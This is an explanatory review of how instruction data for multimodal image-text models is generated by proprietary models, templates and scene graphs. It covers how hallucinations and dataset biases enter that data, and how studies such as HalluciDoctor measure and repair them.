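# Training Multimodal Models on Instruction Data Generated by Proprietary Models: Errors, Biases and Their Effects

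## How instruction data for multimodal models is generated

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes sound or video, along with text and answers in text. People use such models to ask about photographs, charts, documents and screenshots. Developers train the model on instruction data, which consists of requests paired with the responses it should give. Since 2023 much of this has been generated data, meaning text that another model wrote or that a program produced by filling in a fixed sentence pattern. That model or program is called the generator. It is often a proprietary model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights and training data are secret and which outsiders can use only through its owner's service.

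Generated responses sometimes contain hallucinations, statements about things the image does not show. They can also reproduce gaps and skews in the image collections used to generate them. The generation method partly determines how much these flaws affect the trained model, and methods vary considerably.

### The parts of a multimodal model

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder, which is a neural network, divides the picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A connector, a small set of layers between the two, converts the encoder's numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches as if they were extra words before the question.

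*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLaVA, which joins an existing encoder (CLIP) to an existing language model (Vicuna) with about the simplest connector possible. The connector computes H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output for an image, W is a single matrix of trainable numbers, and H has the same dimensions as the language model's word vectors.

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still calls the combination of encoder, connector and language model the common design, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a two-layer network that merges each block of four patches into one visual token. The order of training has changed more. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 trains natively on interleaved text, images and video, although a vision encoder still feeds the language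 model.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W on 595,000 images with short captions, so that the image vectors would line up with the word vectors. The second stage was instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model on pairs of instructions and desired responses so that it follows requests. In this stage, they kept the encoder frozen and trained both W and the language model on 158,000 generated examples.

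A model trained only on captions tends to describe the picture whatever the question. For example, Liu and colleagues showed BLIP-2, a model trained on image-text pairs without instruction data, a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi and asked what was unusual about it. BLIP-2 replied that a man was sitting on the back of a yellow cab. Instruction tuning is meant to teach models to answer the question instead.

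The training objective matters for everything that follows. For a response with tokens x₁ to x_L, the model learns to raise the product

p(response | image, instruction) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The loss is computed only on the response tokens, with the question and the image as context. It has no term for whether the response is true of the image. If the response mentions a dog and the photograph has none, training raises the probability of "dog" just as it would if the photograph showed one. A training response that is wrong about its image contains an annotation error.

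### Why developers turned to generated data

Captioned images were plentiful in 2023. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) reports 591,753 human-written captions for the 118,287 training images in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, or about five per image. COCO also has boxes drawn around objects of 80 kinds. Liu and colleagues note, however, that there was little dialogue data about images, partly because crowdsourcing it is slow and the task is hard to specify. Putting "Describe the image concisely" before a caption turns it into an instruction example, but a dataset made only of such examples has little variety and no reasoning.

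*Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows how much work it takes to build instruction data by hand. The team put 21 candidates through two rounds of training and testing and hired seven, all graduate students in computer science. Two senior doctoral students reviewed each revision of the written instructions, and for each newly invented task the team solved 20 instances by hand to check whether human answers agreed with the stored ones. The finished dataset has 187 tasks and about 1.66 million instances. However, its target responses came from academic datasets, where a complete answer may be "Yes" or "British Aerospace", which is less than users of a chat assistant expect.

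GPT-4 could write long, fluent answers at low cost, and it had a good reputation as an annotator. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models of the ChatGPT family match and sometimes beat crowd workers on text annotation. It calls the use of synthetic data widespread, but warns that the generator's hallucinations and biases can pass into the dataset. The evidence about annotation concerns text, whereas the first large datasets required the model to describe photographs it could not see, which is a different task from labelling a paragraph it can read.

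### Captions and boxes in place of the image

Liu and colleagues generated LLaVA's instruction data with versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT that accepted only text, so they gave the models a written description of each COCO image instead of the image itself.

1. They collected the image's human captions and its object boxes, and wrote both out as text. A box becomes a label with four numbers, such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]", which locate the object as fractions of the picture's width and height.
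2. They composed a few example outputs by hand. These were the only new human annotations in the process.
3. They sent GPT-4 the examples, the stand-in and a prompt. The prompt for conversations includes the sentence "Answer all questions as you are seeing the image", and it asks only for questions with definite answers.
4. They attached the returned text to the actual photograph, which had played no part until then.

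The 158,000 examples comprise 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of what the paper calls complex reasoning, such as reasoning about the challenges that people in a photograph face. Bounding boxes were worth including because GPT-4 could interpret their coordinates, though ChatGPT did so poorly, according to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023).

The generator has to supply details that its input lacks. In one published example, the photograph shows people loading a car in an underground garage, and GPT-4 received five captions and twelve bounding boxes in place of the image. Its description puts a backpack "near the left rear wheel", although no caption or box mentions a wheel. GPT-4 inferred the wheel's rough position from the coordinates, which may be right, but nothing in its input could confirm it. The rule about definite answers is of limited help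 here because the generator has to judge from the text alone what is visible in the picture.

GPT-4 has less to infer about an image when the text describing it is more detailed. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built their dataset, LRV-Instruction, using Visual Genome, where an image typically has 21 regions, each with a caption and coordinates. They also told GPT-4 to keep answers under 30 words, reasoning that long answers leave more room for unrelated detail.

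Text-only generation is still used even though the restriction that led to it no longer applies. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), a language model invents scripts of episodes that describe sights, speech and other sounds. These scripts serve as training data without any underlying images or recordings, so there is no image for the text to contradict.

### A generator that sees the image

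Late in 2023, developers gained access to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. *ShareGPT4V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference this made with a COCO photograph of a railway platform. One human caption describes people waiting for a train to arrive, and another describes them watching a train leave. The text in LLaVA's dataset combines both: people wait for the train to arrive, the train is already on the tracks, and some of them anticipate its departure. Given the photograph, GPT-4V describes a green train moving away and reads out the signs on the platform.

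Chen and colleagues collected about 100,000 such descriptions. They used a base prompt to request the objects in each image, their appearance and their positions. They added further prompts depending on the image's source, for example to request the name and location of a landmark, and some prompts also requested aesthetic judgements. The descriptions average 942 characters, compared with 609 for LLaVA's and 52 for COCO's captions. The researchers then trained a smaller captioning model on these descriptions and used it to describe 1.2 million more images, so most of the final dataset was generated by a model that was itself trained on generated data.

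Some generators receive annotations as well as the image. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, gave GPT-4V both the photograph and its boxes for 110,000 images, because they found that text-only generation makes errors in fine details such as colour and location. A generator that sees the image still has freedom to elaborate, and the prompt may encourage it to do so. *POINTS* (2024) prints a prompt for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, that requests two questions requiring complex reasoning, with detail "to make the content more convincing and well-organize". LLaVA's prompt contains a nearly identical phrase. Such detail makes a response more convincing whether or not the image supports it.

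### Templates filled from annotations

The remaining method generates text from templates, without a language model. A template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots, such as "How many [colour] [objects] are there?" A program fills the slots and computes the answer from existing annotations.

In *ProVision*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) used programs to generate instruction data from scene graphs. A scene graph represents each object in an image as a node with attributes such as colour and material, and each relation between objects, such as a man holding a cup, as a directed link. The team wrote 24 programs that generate questions about one image and 14 that generate questions comparing several. Each single-image program uses hundreds of templates, and the team produced more than 10 million examples in total. The researchers argue that the programs cannot hallucinate as long as the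 scene graphs are accurate.

Part of ProVision was built from scene graphs that people made for Visual Genome. For other images, Zhang and colleagues used a chain of models to detect the objects, outline them, name their attributes and relations, and estimate their depth. A mistake by any of these models becomes a confidently stated answer in the training data. Templates also limit which questions a dataset can contain, which is more a bias than an error.

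Current datasets combine these methods. Clark and colleagues trained Molmo2 on captions that people spoke aloud, a million question-answer pairs that a language model wrote from machine-generated video captions, and questions converted by rule from older object-tracking annotations. For one portion of the data, annotators wrote questions, a language model drafted answers from captions, and the annotators accepted or corrected them. Most pipelines still depend on existing photographs, but *Genesis* (2026) proposes generating new images as well.

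### One photograph, three methods

An invented example in COCO's format shows where errors enter the data. A man sits on a park bench with a newspaper on his lap. A white dog is asleep under the bench, and a blue bicycle leans against the bench's left end. Behind them, to the right, a woman with a backpack is walking away between the trees. The bicycle is hers. A small sign by the path reads "No camping".

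Two annotators wrote captions: "A man sits on a bench next to his bicycle" and "A man and a dog resting in a park". A third drew four boxes, with the numbers giving the left, top, right and bottom edges:

- person: [0.42, 0.30, 0.58, 0.78]
- bench: [0.30, 0.50, 0.75, 0.85]
- dog: [0.55, 0.74, 0.72, 0.92]
- bicycle: [0.08, 0.38, 0.33, 0.86]

Nobody drew boxes around the woman or her backpack. The sign and the newspaper have no boxes either, because COCO's 80 object categories don't include them. Each method could turn this material into many correct examples, but it could also produce the following.

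| Method | Training text | What the photograph shows | Where the error enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only generator | "There is one person in the image." | Two people | Missing annotation |
| Text-only generator | "The man has cycled to the park." | The bicycle is the woman's | A caption writer's guess, which the generator extends |
| Text-only generator | "The dog lies in front of the bench, looking up at its owner." | The dog is asleep under the bench | Guess by the generator |
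| Generator that sees the image | "A sign by the path reads 'No cycling'." | "No camping" | Guess by the generator |
| Generator that sees the image | "A retired man enjoys a quiet Sunday morning." | Nothing indicates the day or his occupation | Guess by the generator, which the prompt invites |
| Template | "Is there a backpack in the image? No." | The woman is wearing one | Missing annotation |
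| Template | "What is to the left of the dog? The bench." | The dog is under the bench; the man and the bicycle are also to its left | Ambiguous template |

The dog's position is a guess because boxes don't record depth. The dog's box overlaps the bench's, so the dog could equally be under the bench or in front of it. The template's answer comes from comparing the centres of the boxes. The bench's centre is at 0.525 of the picture's width and the dog's is at 0.635, so the bench counts as being on the left, even though it extends past the dog on both sides. The centres of the man (0.50) and the bicycle (0.205) are also to the left of the dog's, so either would be an equally good answer, but the training data marks only one as correct.

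The missing box for the woman misleads both the text-only generator and the template program. The text-only generator could hedge by writing that a man is visible, but the template program treats any object without a box as absent. A generator that sees the image can mention her, but if the developer also supplies the boxes, the two sources conflict and its output may match either.

The fourth source of error, common to all three methods, is that nobody compares every text with its photograph. Doing so would catch all the errors in the table, but it would also bring back much of the cost that the generator saved. Developers who do check usually take a sample. For LRV-Instruction, ten expert annotators checked 500 of more than 400,000 examples. Such a check can estimate how many errors a dataset has, but it leaves nearly all of them in place.

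### Kinds of error, and how benchmarks register them

An error's effect on training may depend on whether it is random or systematic. Random errors are unrelated to any recognizable feature of the image or question, as when an annotator's attention lapses and an object of any kind goes unboxed. Systematic errors recur in the same direction for the same kind of image or question. If annotators regularly skip small figures in the background, answers about the number of people in street scenes and parks will regularly be too low. Gaps in a source dataset also cause systematic errors. Visual Genome's region captions do not cover facial expressions, so every answer about one would have been a guess, and Liu and colleagues removed all such questions from LRV-Instruction. Over many examples, random errors should partly cancel out and systematic errors should add up, but this is a hypothesis to test.

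A model inherits an error or bias when it reproduces one from its training data, and amplifies a bias when it shows it more strongly than the data did. Suppose that 70% of the training descriptions of benches also mention a person. A model that mentions a person in 70% of its own descriptions of comparable photographs has the same tendency as its data, and one that does so in 85% has a stronger tendency. It is harder to show that the instruction data caused the tendency. Liu and colleagues point out that LLaVA can also take biases from the encoder and the language model it started from, and either may have associated benches with people before instruction tuning began. A convincing test therefore needs a second model that differs only in its instruction data.

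Four measures recur in this research:

- CHAIR checks a model's image descriptions against a list of the objects present, and gives either the share of mentioned objects that are absent or the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object.
- POPE, by Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about absent objects chosen at random, for being common in the dataset, or for often appearing alongside the objects that are present.
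- MME, by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, asks two hand-written yes-or-no questions about each image in 14 subtasks of perception and reasoning, for up to 2,800 points by the count in *MM-LIMA* (2023).
- LLaVA-Bench, from the LLaVA paper, has text-only GPT-4 grade a model's free-form answers from 1 to 10, next to reference answers that GPT-4 wrote from descriptions of the images.

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses POPE. But POPE's questions also come from a template filled from annotations or from the output of an automatic segmentation tool. If the park photograph were in its test set, POPE would count "no" as the correct answer to the question about a backpack, and a model trained on data with the same missing box would score a point for repeating the error. The judge in LLaVA-Bench works from a written description without seeing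 the picture, as the generator of LLaVA's training data did, so it can fault an answer only on what the description covers.

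## Counting and repairing errors in generated datasets

### What an error rate counts

An audit of generated data compares responses with their images and reports an error rate, which depends heavily on the denominator. For example, CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues proposed for short captions in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), measures both the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated and the share of captions that contain a hallucinated object.

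Suppose a caption of the park photograph mentions the man, the dog, the bicycle and a car. There is no car in the photograph, so the per-object rate is 25% and the per-caption rate is 100%. Neither rate reflects the fact that the bicycle belongs to someone else or penalizes omissions, so a model can avoid hallucinations by saying very little.

The gap between the error rate per statement and the error rate per response widens as responses get longer. If each of n statements in a response is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the response contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 3% of statements are wrong, this is about 26% for ten statements and 78% for fifty. A dataset of fifty-statement responses could therefore have an error rate of 3% or 78%, depending on whether the auditor counts statements or responses. Errors probably cluster, since a generator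 that misreads a scene will get several things wrong at once, and this lowers the share of responses affected.

*Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* compares two copies of one model, the first tuned on LLaVA's data and the second on questions and answers that GPT models had to keep within the content of COCO captions. When asked "What objects are in the image?", the first copy named an absent object in 76% of its answers and the second in 9%. But LLaVA's training answers average 60.7 words and the caption-based ones 5.4, so the first copy had probably learned to give longer answers, which leave far more room for error. Length can't fully explain the gap, because the second copy also named more of the objects that were present (32% against 21%).

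### An audit with models as the reference

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, applied CHAIR to training data instead of model output. They split the responses into sentences, extracted the objects, relations and attributes in each one, and computed three rates:

- CHAIR_obj is the share of sentences that mention an object the image does not contain. One LLaVA response mentions "a few traffic lights" that are not there.
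- CHAIR_rel is the share of sentences that state a wrong relation. In the same response people have gathered to fly kites, when in fact they are sitting and watching.
- CHAIR_attri is the share of sentences that give an object a wrong property, such as its size, colour or state.

For relations and attributes they considered only objects that are present, so that an invented traffic light does not count again for its colour.

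For LLaVA's 158,000 examples, the rates were 28.1% for objects, 36.0% for relations and 33.7% for attributes. For the 3,500 examples used to tune MiniGPT-4, another early multimodal model, the rates were 22.6%, 35.6% and 31.6%. ChatGPT had produced those examples by editing existing detailed descriptions.

The often-quoted 32.6% for LLaVA is the mean of its three error rates, not the share of sentences that contain an error. That share is at least 36.0%, the highest of the three rates, and could be much higher because different kinds of error may occur in different sentences. The share of whole responses with an error would be higher still. If each sentence had a 28.1% chance of naming an absent object, independently of the others, about 81% of five-sentence responses would name at least one.

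The reference labels for these rates came from models rather than people. COCO's annotations contain little information about relations and attributes, so Yu and colleagues used GroundingDINO, an object detector, to list the objects in each image, and BLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, to determine whether a relation or attribute was present. Mistakes by these models can raise or lower the rates. If the detector misses a small backpack, a true sentence about it counts as a hallucination, and if it reports a backpack that isn't there, a false sentence counts as correct.

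The object rate is probably the most reliable of the three. A similarity score detects wrong relations poorly, because a photograph of a man on a bench may score almost as high with "a man beside a bench" as with the correct phrase. Yu and colleagues call the labels pseudo-labels and acknowledge that the method depends on accurate annotation.

### Deleting unsupported claims

The researchers then tried to repair the data automatically. They reasoned that different models asked about something that is not in an image will tend to give different answers. The procedure has five steps:

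1. A parser breaks the response into short claims about objects, attributes or relations, such as "man next to river".
2. ChatGPT writes a question that the claim would answer, such as "What is the man's proximity to the river?"
3. Three multimodal models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) answer the question. They receive the image and the question, but not the original response.
4. A text-comparison model scores from 0 to 1 how well each answer agrees with the claim. If the mean of the three scores is below 0.5, the claim counts as a hallucination.
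5. ChatGPT rewrites the response without the rejected claims. Its prompt tells it to remove wrong phrases and not to put others in their place.

Because the scores are averaged, a claim can fail even when one model confirms it. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.47. Some questions also presuppose part of what they should test. In the example prompt, the question for the claim "man fish on lawn" is "Where is the man fishing?" The answers can contradict the claimed location, but they are unlikely to reveal that nobody is fishing.

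One published example describes a girl reading on the floor of a purple living room. The procedure removed a sentence about a bird perched near the top of the scene, changed "living room" to "room", and cut the positions of two chairs. It kept the remark that two teddy bears are "probably relating to the girl's playtime", a guess that no object detector could confirm or refute. Because the procedure only deletes, it removes a wrong count of people without adding the correct one.

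### Adding unusual combinations

Yu and colleagues noticed that the hallucinated objects were often things that usually appear with something else in the picture, as cars do with roads. Deleting the false mentions of cars leaves the strong association between cars and roads in the remaining data. The team therefore added images in which the hallucinated object appears with things it accompanies less often. They generated the object with text-to-image models, used a language model to choose its position and size, and added a sentence of the form "There is also a car in the image" to the description.

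The difficulty is to find scenes that are unusual for the object but still plausible. Call the hallucinated object o and its most frequent companion o*. For every other object, let n be how often it appears with o, m how often it appears with o*, and n* how often o and o* appear together. The score multiplies two factors:

S = (n* / max(n, 1)) × (m / n*)

The first factor is higher for objects that rarely appear with o. The second is higher for objects that often appear with o's usual companion, and the researchers cap it at 1. When the cap does not apply, n* cancels and S is m divided by n. As an example with invented counts, suppose o is a hallucinated car and its usual companion is a road. If benches appear 400 times with roads and 50 times with cars, they score 8. If cakes appear twice with roads and five times with cars, they score 0.4. The procedure would therefore add a car to a scene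 with a bench rather than to one with a cake.

### Results of the repair and of retraining

Yu and colleagues tested the effect on trained models by tuning MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on the different versions of LLaVA's data. Both models had seven billion parameters and had already learned to connect images with text. The tuned versions of each model differed only in their instruction data. The team trained only the connector in MiniGPT-4 and only a small set of added weights in mPLUG-Owl. They asked each tuned model for detailed descriptions of 500 images that were not in LLaVA's data. All figures in the table are percentages of sentences.

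| | Absent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | | | |
| LLaVA, original | 28.1 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| LLaVA, repaired | 8.3 | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| MiniGPT-4's data, original | 22.6 | 35.6 | 31.6 |
| MiniGPT-4's data, repaired | 13.3 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| **Descriptions by MiniGPT-4 after training on** | | | |
| LLaVA, original | 35.0 | 34.8 | 26.3 |
| LLaVA, repaired | 19.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
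| LLaVA, repaired and expanded | 16.6 | 17.1 | 20.3 |
| **Descriptions by mPLUG-Owl after training on** | | | |
| LLaVA, original | 32.6 | 32.0 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA, repaired | 22.2 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| LLaVA, repaired and expanded | 19.3 | 17.6 | 16.5 |

The repair removed about 70% of the sentences that mentioned absent objects from LLaVA's data, but less than half of those with wrong relations. Afterwards, one sentence in five still contained a wrong relation by the study's own measure. Retraining on the repaired data reduced all three kinds of error in both models, and the added images reduced them further. Since only the data differed, this is good evidence that errors in instruction data cause some of the errors in a trained model.

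The table cannot show that training amplified the errors, because the 28.1% in the original data and the 35.0% in MiniGPT-4's descriptions come from different images and different reference labels. MiniGPT-4's rate also depends on the denominator, since absent objects appeared in 35.0% of its sentences but made up only 12.0% of its individual object mentions.

General performance also rose. MiniGPT-4's MME score went from 1,149 to 1,207 with the repaired data and to 1,276 with the expanded data. mPLUG-Owl's score went from 1,243 to 1,325 with the repaired data and to 1,417 with the expanded data.

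### How strict the repair should be

The result depends on the 0.5 cut-off. The supplement to *HalluciDoctor* compares several values for MiniGPT-4, using the mean of six CHAIR rates (three per sentence and three per mention):

| Cut-off | Mean CHAIR, % (lower is better) | MME score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 21.7 | 1,148.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.9 | 1,153.2 |
| 0.3 | 16.1 | 1,178.6 |
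| 0.5 | 13.8 | 1,207.2 |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 1,012.9 |
| 0.9 | 13.6 | 739.1 |

A developer who looked only at hallucinations would choose a cut-off of 0.9, which gives the lowest CHAIR score but by far the worst MME score. Yu and colleagues suggest that such a strict cut-off removes nearly every claim, including true ones. The CHAIR score does not reflect this loss because it does not measure omissions.

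They chose a cut-off of 0.5 because it did well on these two benchmarks, which they also used to report their main results. This makes the method look somewhat better than it is, but cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.3 also improve both scores, so the effect does not depend on the exact value. The paper's headline figure, a 44.6% reduction in hallucinations, is the fall in the same mean from 21.7% to 12.0% once the added images are included.

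### Objections to the study

The most serious objection is that related models are used both to repair the data and to evaluate the result. BLIP supplied the reference for relations and attributes in the training data, and its successors BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP are two of the three models used to choose what to delete. BLIP-2 and GroundingDINO also added labels to the 500 test images. MiniGPT-4 is used to choose deletions too, and is then one of the two models retrained on the repaired data. If the BLIP models all miss the same errors, the repair will leave those errors in the data and the measurement will not count them. If they all wrongly reject a true claim, deleting it will look like an improvement. The measured fall in wrong relations and attributes may therefore be larger than the real one.

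Two other checks in the study are less exposed to this problem. One is POPE, whose questions about objects are mostly based on human annotations. After the repair, MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE rose from 75.1% to 79.1% when the absent objects in the questions were chosen at random, and from 63.2% to 68.5% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. With the added images, the second figure rose to 71.9%.

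The other check is a manual review of 200 instructions, in which the total accuracy score rose from 371 to 451 while the quality score fell from 412 to 405. If the reviewers used the 0-to-3 scale from the paper's other human evaluation, mean accuracy rose from about 1.9 to 2.3. This supports a real improvement, though a smaller one than the fall in absent objects from 28.1% to 8.3%.

A second objection is that repair shortens the responses, by about 9% for LLaVA and 13% for MiniGPT-4, so they contain fewer statements that could be wrong. But deleting 9% of claims at random would lower the share of sentences that mention absent objects only from 28.1% to about 26%. The researchers also asked the retrained models for descriptions of similar length. Shortening therefore explains little of the result, although a training run on randomly shortened responses would test this more directly.

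### Human audits of data from later generators

Yu and colleagues studied data from 2023, which GPT-4 generated without seeing the images. Since 2025, audits of samples from GPT-4o and other newer generators have found faults in anywhere from 0.4% to about 70% of items. These figures depend as much on how faults were counted as on the generators.

The highest error rate comes from medicine. In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o wrote reports from endoscopy images and a prompt covering 12 diagnostic questions, and gastroenterologists checked them sentence by sentence. Only 30.39% of the reports were entirely correct. Another 67.84% mixed correct and incorrect sentences, and in 1.7% every sentence contained an error. Although about 70% of the reports contained errors, the share of incorrect sentences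 may have been far lower. If each report had twelve sentences and errors occurred independently, an error rate of 9.5% per sentence would leave about 30% of reports entirely correct.

The lowest figure also comes from medicine. For *CliQ-RRG* (2026), experts reviewed 500 generated question-answer pairs about chest X-rays and found invented findings in two of them, or 0.4%. Six more omitted a finding, and 21 deviated slightly in wording. About 33 pairs, or 6.6%, were less than fully acceptable. Nearly half the pairs concerned a single, unambiguous finding, so the generator had far fewer chances to make a mistake in each of them than in an endoscopy report.

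When responses are very long, a low rate of responses with errors is a reason to question the audit. *AVCap* (2026) reports hallucinations in under 4% of 1,000 training captions for videos with sound. The captions average 416 words, and a single unsupported sight or sound was enough to fail one. If each caption makes 30 independent statements, a rate under 4% means that fewer than about one statement in 700 was wrong. The captions may be that accurate, but the checkers may also have missed errors when comparing such long captions with the videos.

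Auditors can measure how much reviewers overlook by planting errors for them to find. *NextMe-800* (2026) did this when checking generated captions of video from a wearable camera. About a fifth of the captions shown to its four reviewers contained deliberate errors, and it excluded one reviewer who caught too few. The remaining three flagged 11.75% of the 613 segments without planted errors at least once, but more than one reviewer flagged only 3.36%, so the estimated error rate depends on how many reviewers must object. Typical complaints concerned small details, such as confusing the left and right hands.

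*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports a 4% error rate for generated instructions that refer to on-screen elements such as buttons. Three outside annotators checked 100 instructions, and an instruction counted as wrong only if at least two of them rejected it. The generator also had an easy task, since it received each element's name and position.

In *3D-RAD* (2025), eight graduate students with medical knowledge each compared 75 question-answer pairs about scans with the original clinical reports. They marked 53 pairs as inconsistent. The researchers then applied a further rule based on quality scores and reported an accuracy of 96.17%. If no two students judged the same pair, the students checked 600 pairs in total, and the reported accuracy corresponds to 23 failures. Counting all 53 inconsistent pairs as failures would lower the accuracy to 91.2%.

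### What reviewers compare the data with

Reviewers do not always check generated text against the original image or recording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StethoLM*, generated 77,027 instruction-response pairs about heart and lung sounds. Models such as GPT-4o wrote them from the diagnosis and other labels, without hearing the recordings, much as GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's data from captions and bounding boxes. One of the researchers, who has clinical training, compared 70 pairs with those labels. The researcher found that 56 (80%) were accurate, 11 (16%) added plausible medical explanations that the labels did not support, two (3%) added sounds that were not in the labels, and one contradicted its label. Accuracy was 90% for tasks such as detecting a sound and 60% for listing possible diagnoses, a task that encourages elaboration.

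Two invented sounds in a sample of 70 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%. The categories also overlap. One label reads "crackles", and the generated response links severe pneumonia to "coarse crackles" caused by fluid and collapsed air sacs. Wang and colleagues class this as added explanation. But their paper distinguishes coarse crackles from fine ones, so the response also added a property of the recording that nobody had checked. And if a label is wrong, a response that repeats it is still counted as accurate.

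Checking a generated description against the original image does not always settle whether it is wrong, because experts can disagree about what the image shows. In *SAGE* (Oli, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), experts corrected GPT-4o's descriptions of 1,300 endoscopy images from a hospital in Nepal. To measure agreement, three of the experts independently annotated 100 images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.76 for the number of polyps but only 0.51 for anatomical landmarks. A common rule of thumb requires 0.667 for even tentative conclusions, and only two of the six categories exceeded it. Some of the statements marked as hallucinations in such a dataset will be ones that another specialist would have accepted.

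Generated audio captions may be more prone to substantial errors than video captions, as *LAION-BVD* (2026) concludes. Its reviewers judged 106 of 134 generated audio captions (79.1%) accurate. The captions appear to come from Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of proprietary generators.

A generator can also pass on such errors from an earlier model's output. For *Omni-R1* (2025), ChatGPT wrote questions and answers from captions that an audio model had produced, and the researchers noticed that the captions often described music that was not in the recordings. They kept the data and report that training on it could still improve their model.

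Developers who correct their data usually aim for a tolerable error rate. For *CoralVQA* (2025), twelve marine science students reviewed GPT-4o's questions and answers about coral reefs. They removed questions unrelated to the image and corrected positions and answers. A second annotator checked each pair, and experts then sampled 10% of each annotator's work. Any portion less than 95% accurate went back for another check, so a portion with one wrong pair in twenty could pass.

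Some developers do not check generated data for errors. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a dataset of video captions that GPT-4V wrote from still frames taken every two seconds, with no quality control. The paper also reports that generated captions often contain phrases such as "warm atmosphere". CHAIR would not count these phrases as errors, and human reviewers might disagree about whether they are.

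### Tracing a model's errors to its training data

An audit shows that a dataset contains errors, and retraining shows that fewer errors in the data lead to fewer in the model's output. Neither links a particular wrong answer to particular training examples. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) tried to make this link on a small scale, with text only. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 2,676 conversations in which an adviser helps people who want to study abroad. Hosen used most of them to train Mistral-7B, an open language model, as the student (a model that learns from another model's outputs).

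Hosen then drew 40 training answers at random and had one of Anthropic's Claude models check them for factual errors, comparing disputed claims with outside sources. It found clear errors in 11 answers, or 27.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 43%. Including less certain errors raised the count to 16, or 40%. Many of the errors were invented specifics, such as minimum test scores. No person checked the model's verdicts on individual answers, so the true rate could be higher or lower than these estimates.

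To trace the errors, Hosen compared the student with the original Mistral model on 50 new questions. The same family of judge scored both models, and Hosen checked the most sensitive disagreements against official sources. On four questions, only the student's answer contained a false statement. One was that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after at least six months. In general they are not eligible. A training answer contained the same mistake, but with a period of more than 12 months.

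Hosen found training errors of the same class for all four falsehoods, but the matches are loose. One of these was the student's claim that Harvard Medical School requires scores from the GRE, a general admission test for graduate study. Hosen matches it to a training answer that invents entry requirements for a master's programme the school does not offer. Perhaps a quarter of the dataset's answers contain an error, so a search for a similar one would often succeed even if it had not influenced the student. Hosen therefore claims only that the data is sufficient to explain the errors, and proposes a stricter test that has not yet been run. It would compare both models on questions whose closest training answers are verified as correct. If the student did worse only where the closest answers are wrong, the evidence that the data caused the errors would be much stronger.

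## Biases carried over from source datasets and templates

A dataset can be biased even if every response in it is accurate. For example, if the question "Is there a dog in the image?" is paired only with photographs that contain a dog, "yes" is always correct, and a model can learn to give that answer without using the image. Such biases often come from the templates or from the source dataset, meaning the existing images and annotations used to generate the instruction data.

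### What annotators never recorded

A generator that works only from annotations can produce questions only about what they contain. In the park example, a template program will never produce a question about the sign or the newspaper. A benchmark built from the same object categories cannot reveal this gap, because it also lacks questions about those objects.

Li and colleagues built a second version of POPE from objects that SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, found in COCO images. SEEM divides images more finely than COCO's annotators did. On the hardest questions, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.5% and MiniGPT-4's from 66.6% to 61.9%. Mistakes by the tool would also lower these scores, so gaps in the training data may explain only part of the fall.

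Even among the objects a dataset includes, some appear far more often than others. In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) listed the objects in the instruction data of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor. The rarest 98% of object types accounted for only 10% of the examples. On the POPE and MME benchmarks, the model's wrong answers tended to involve rarer things than its correct answers.

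The team then removed some of the examples with common content. It selected each object with probability τ/N, where N is the number of examples that contain the object and τ is a threshold, set at 304 for objects. An object found in 3,040 examples had a 10% chance of selection, and one found in 304 or fewer was always selected. An example stayed in the dataset if enough of its contents were selected. To replace the removed examples, the team generated new images and conversations about rare objects. LLaVA-1.5's average score on 11 benchmarks rose by 4.36% in relative terms, with no more data than before. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the new text and images rather than the better balance.

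### Objects that usually appear together

Photographs of laptops often also show a mouse and a keyboard. A text-only generator given the word "laptop" may add a mouse that its input doesn't mention, and a model trained on many such descriptions can learn to do the same.

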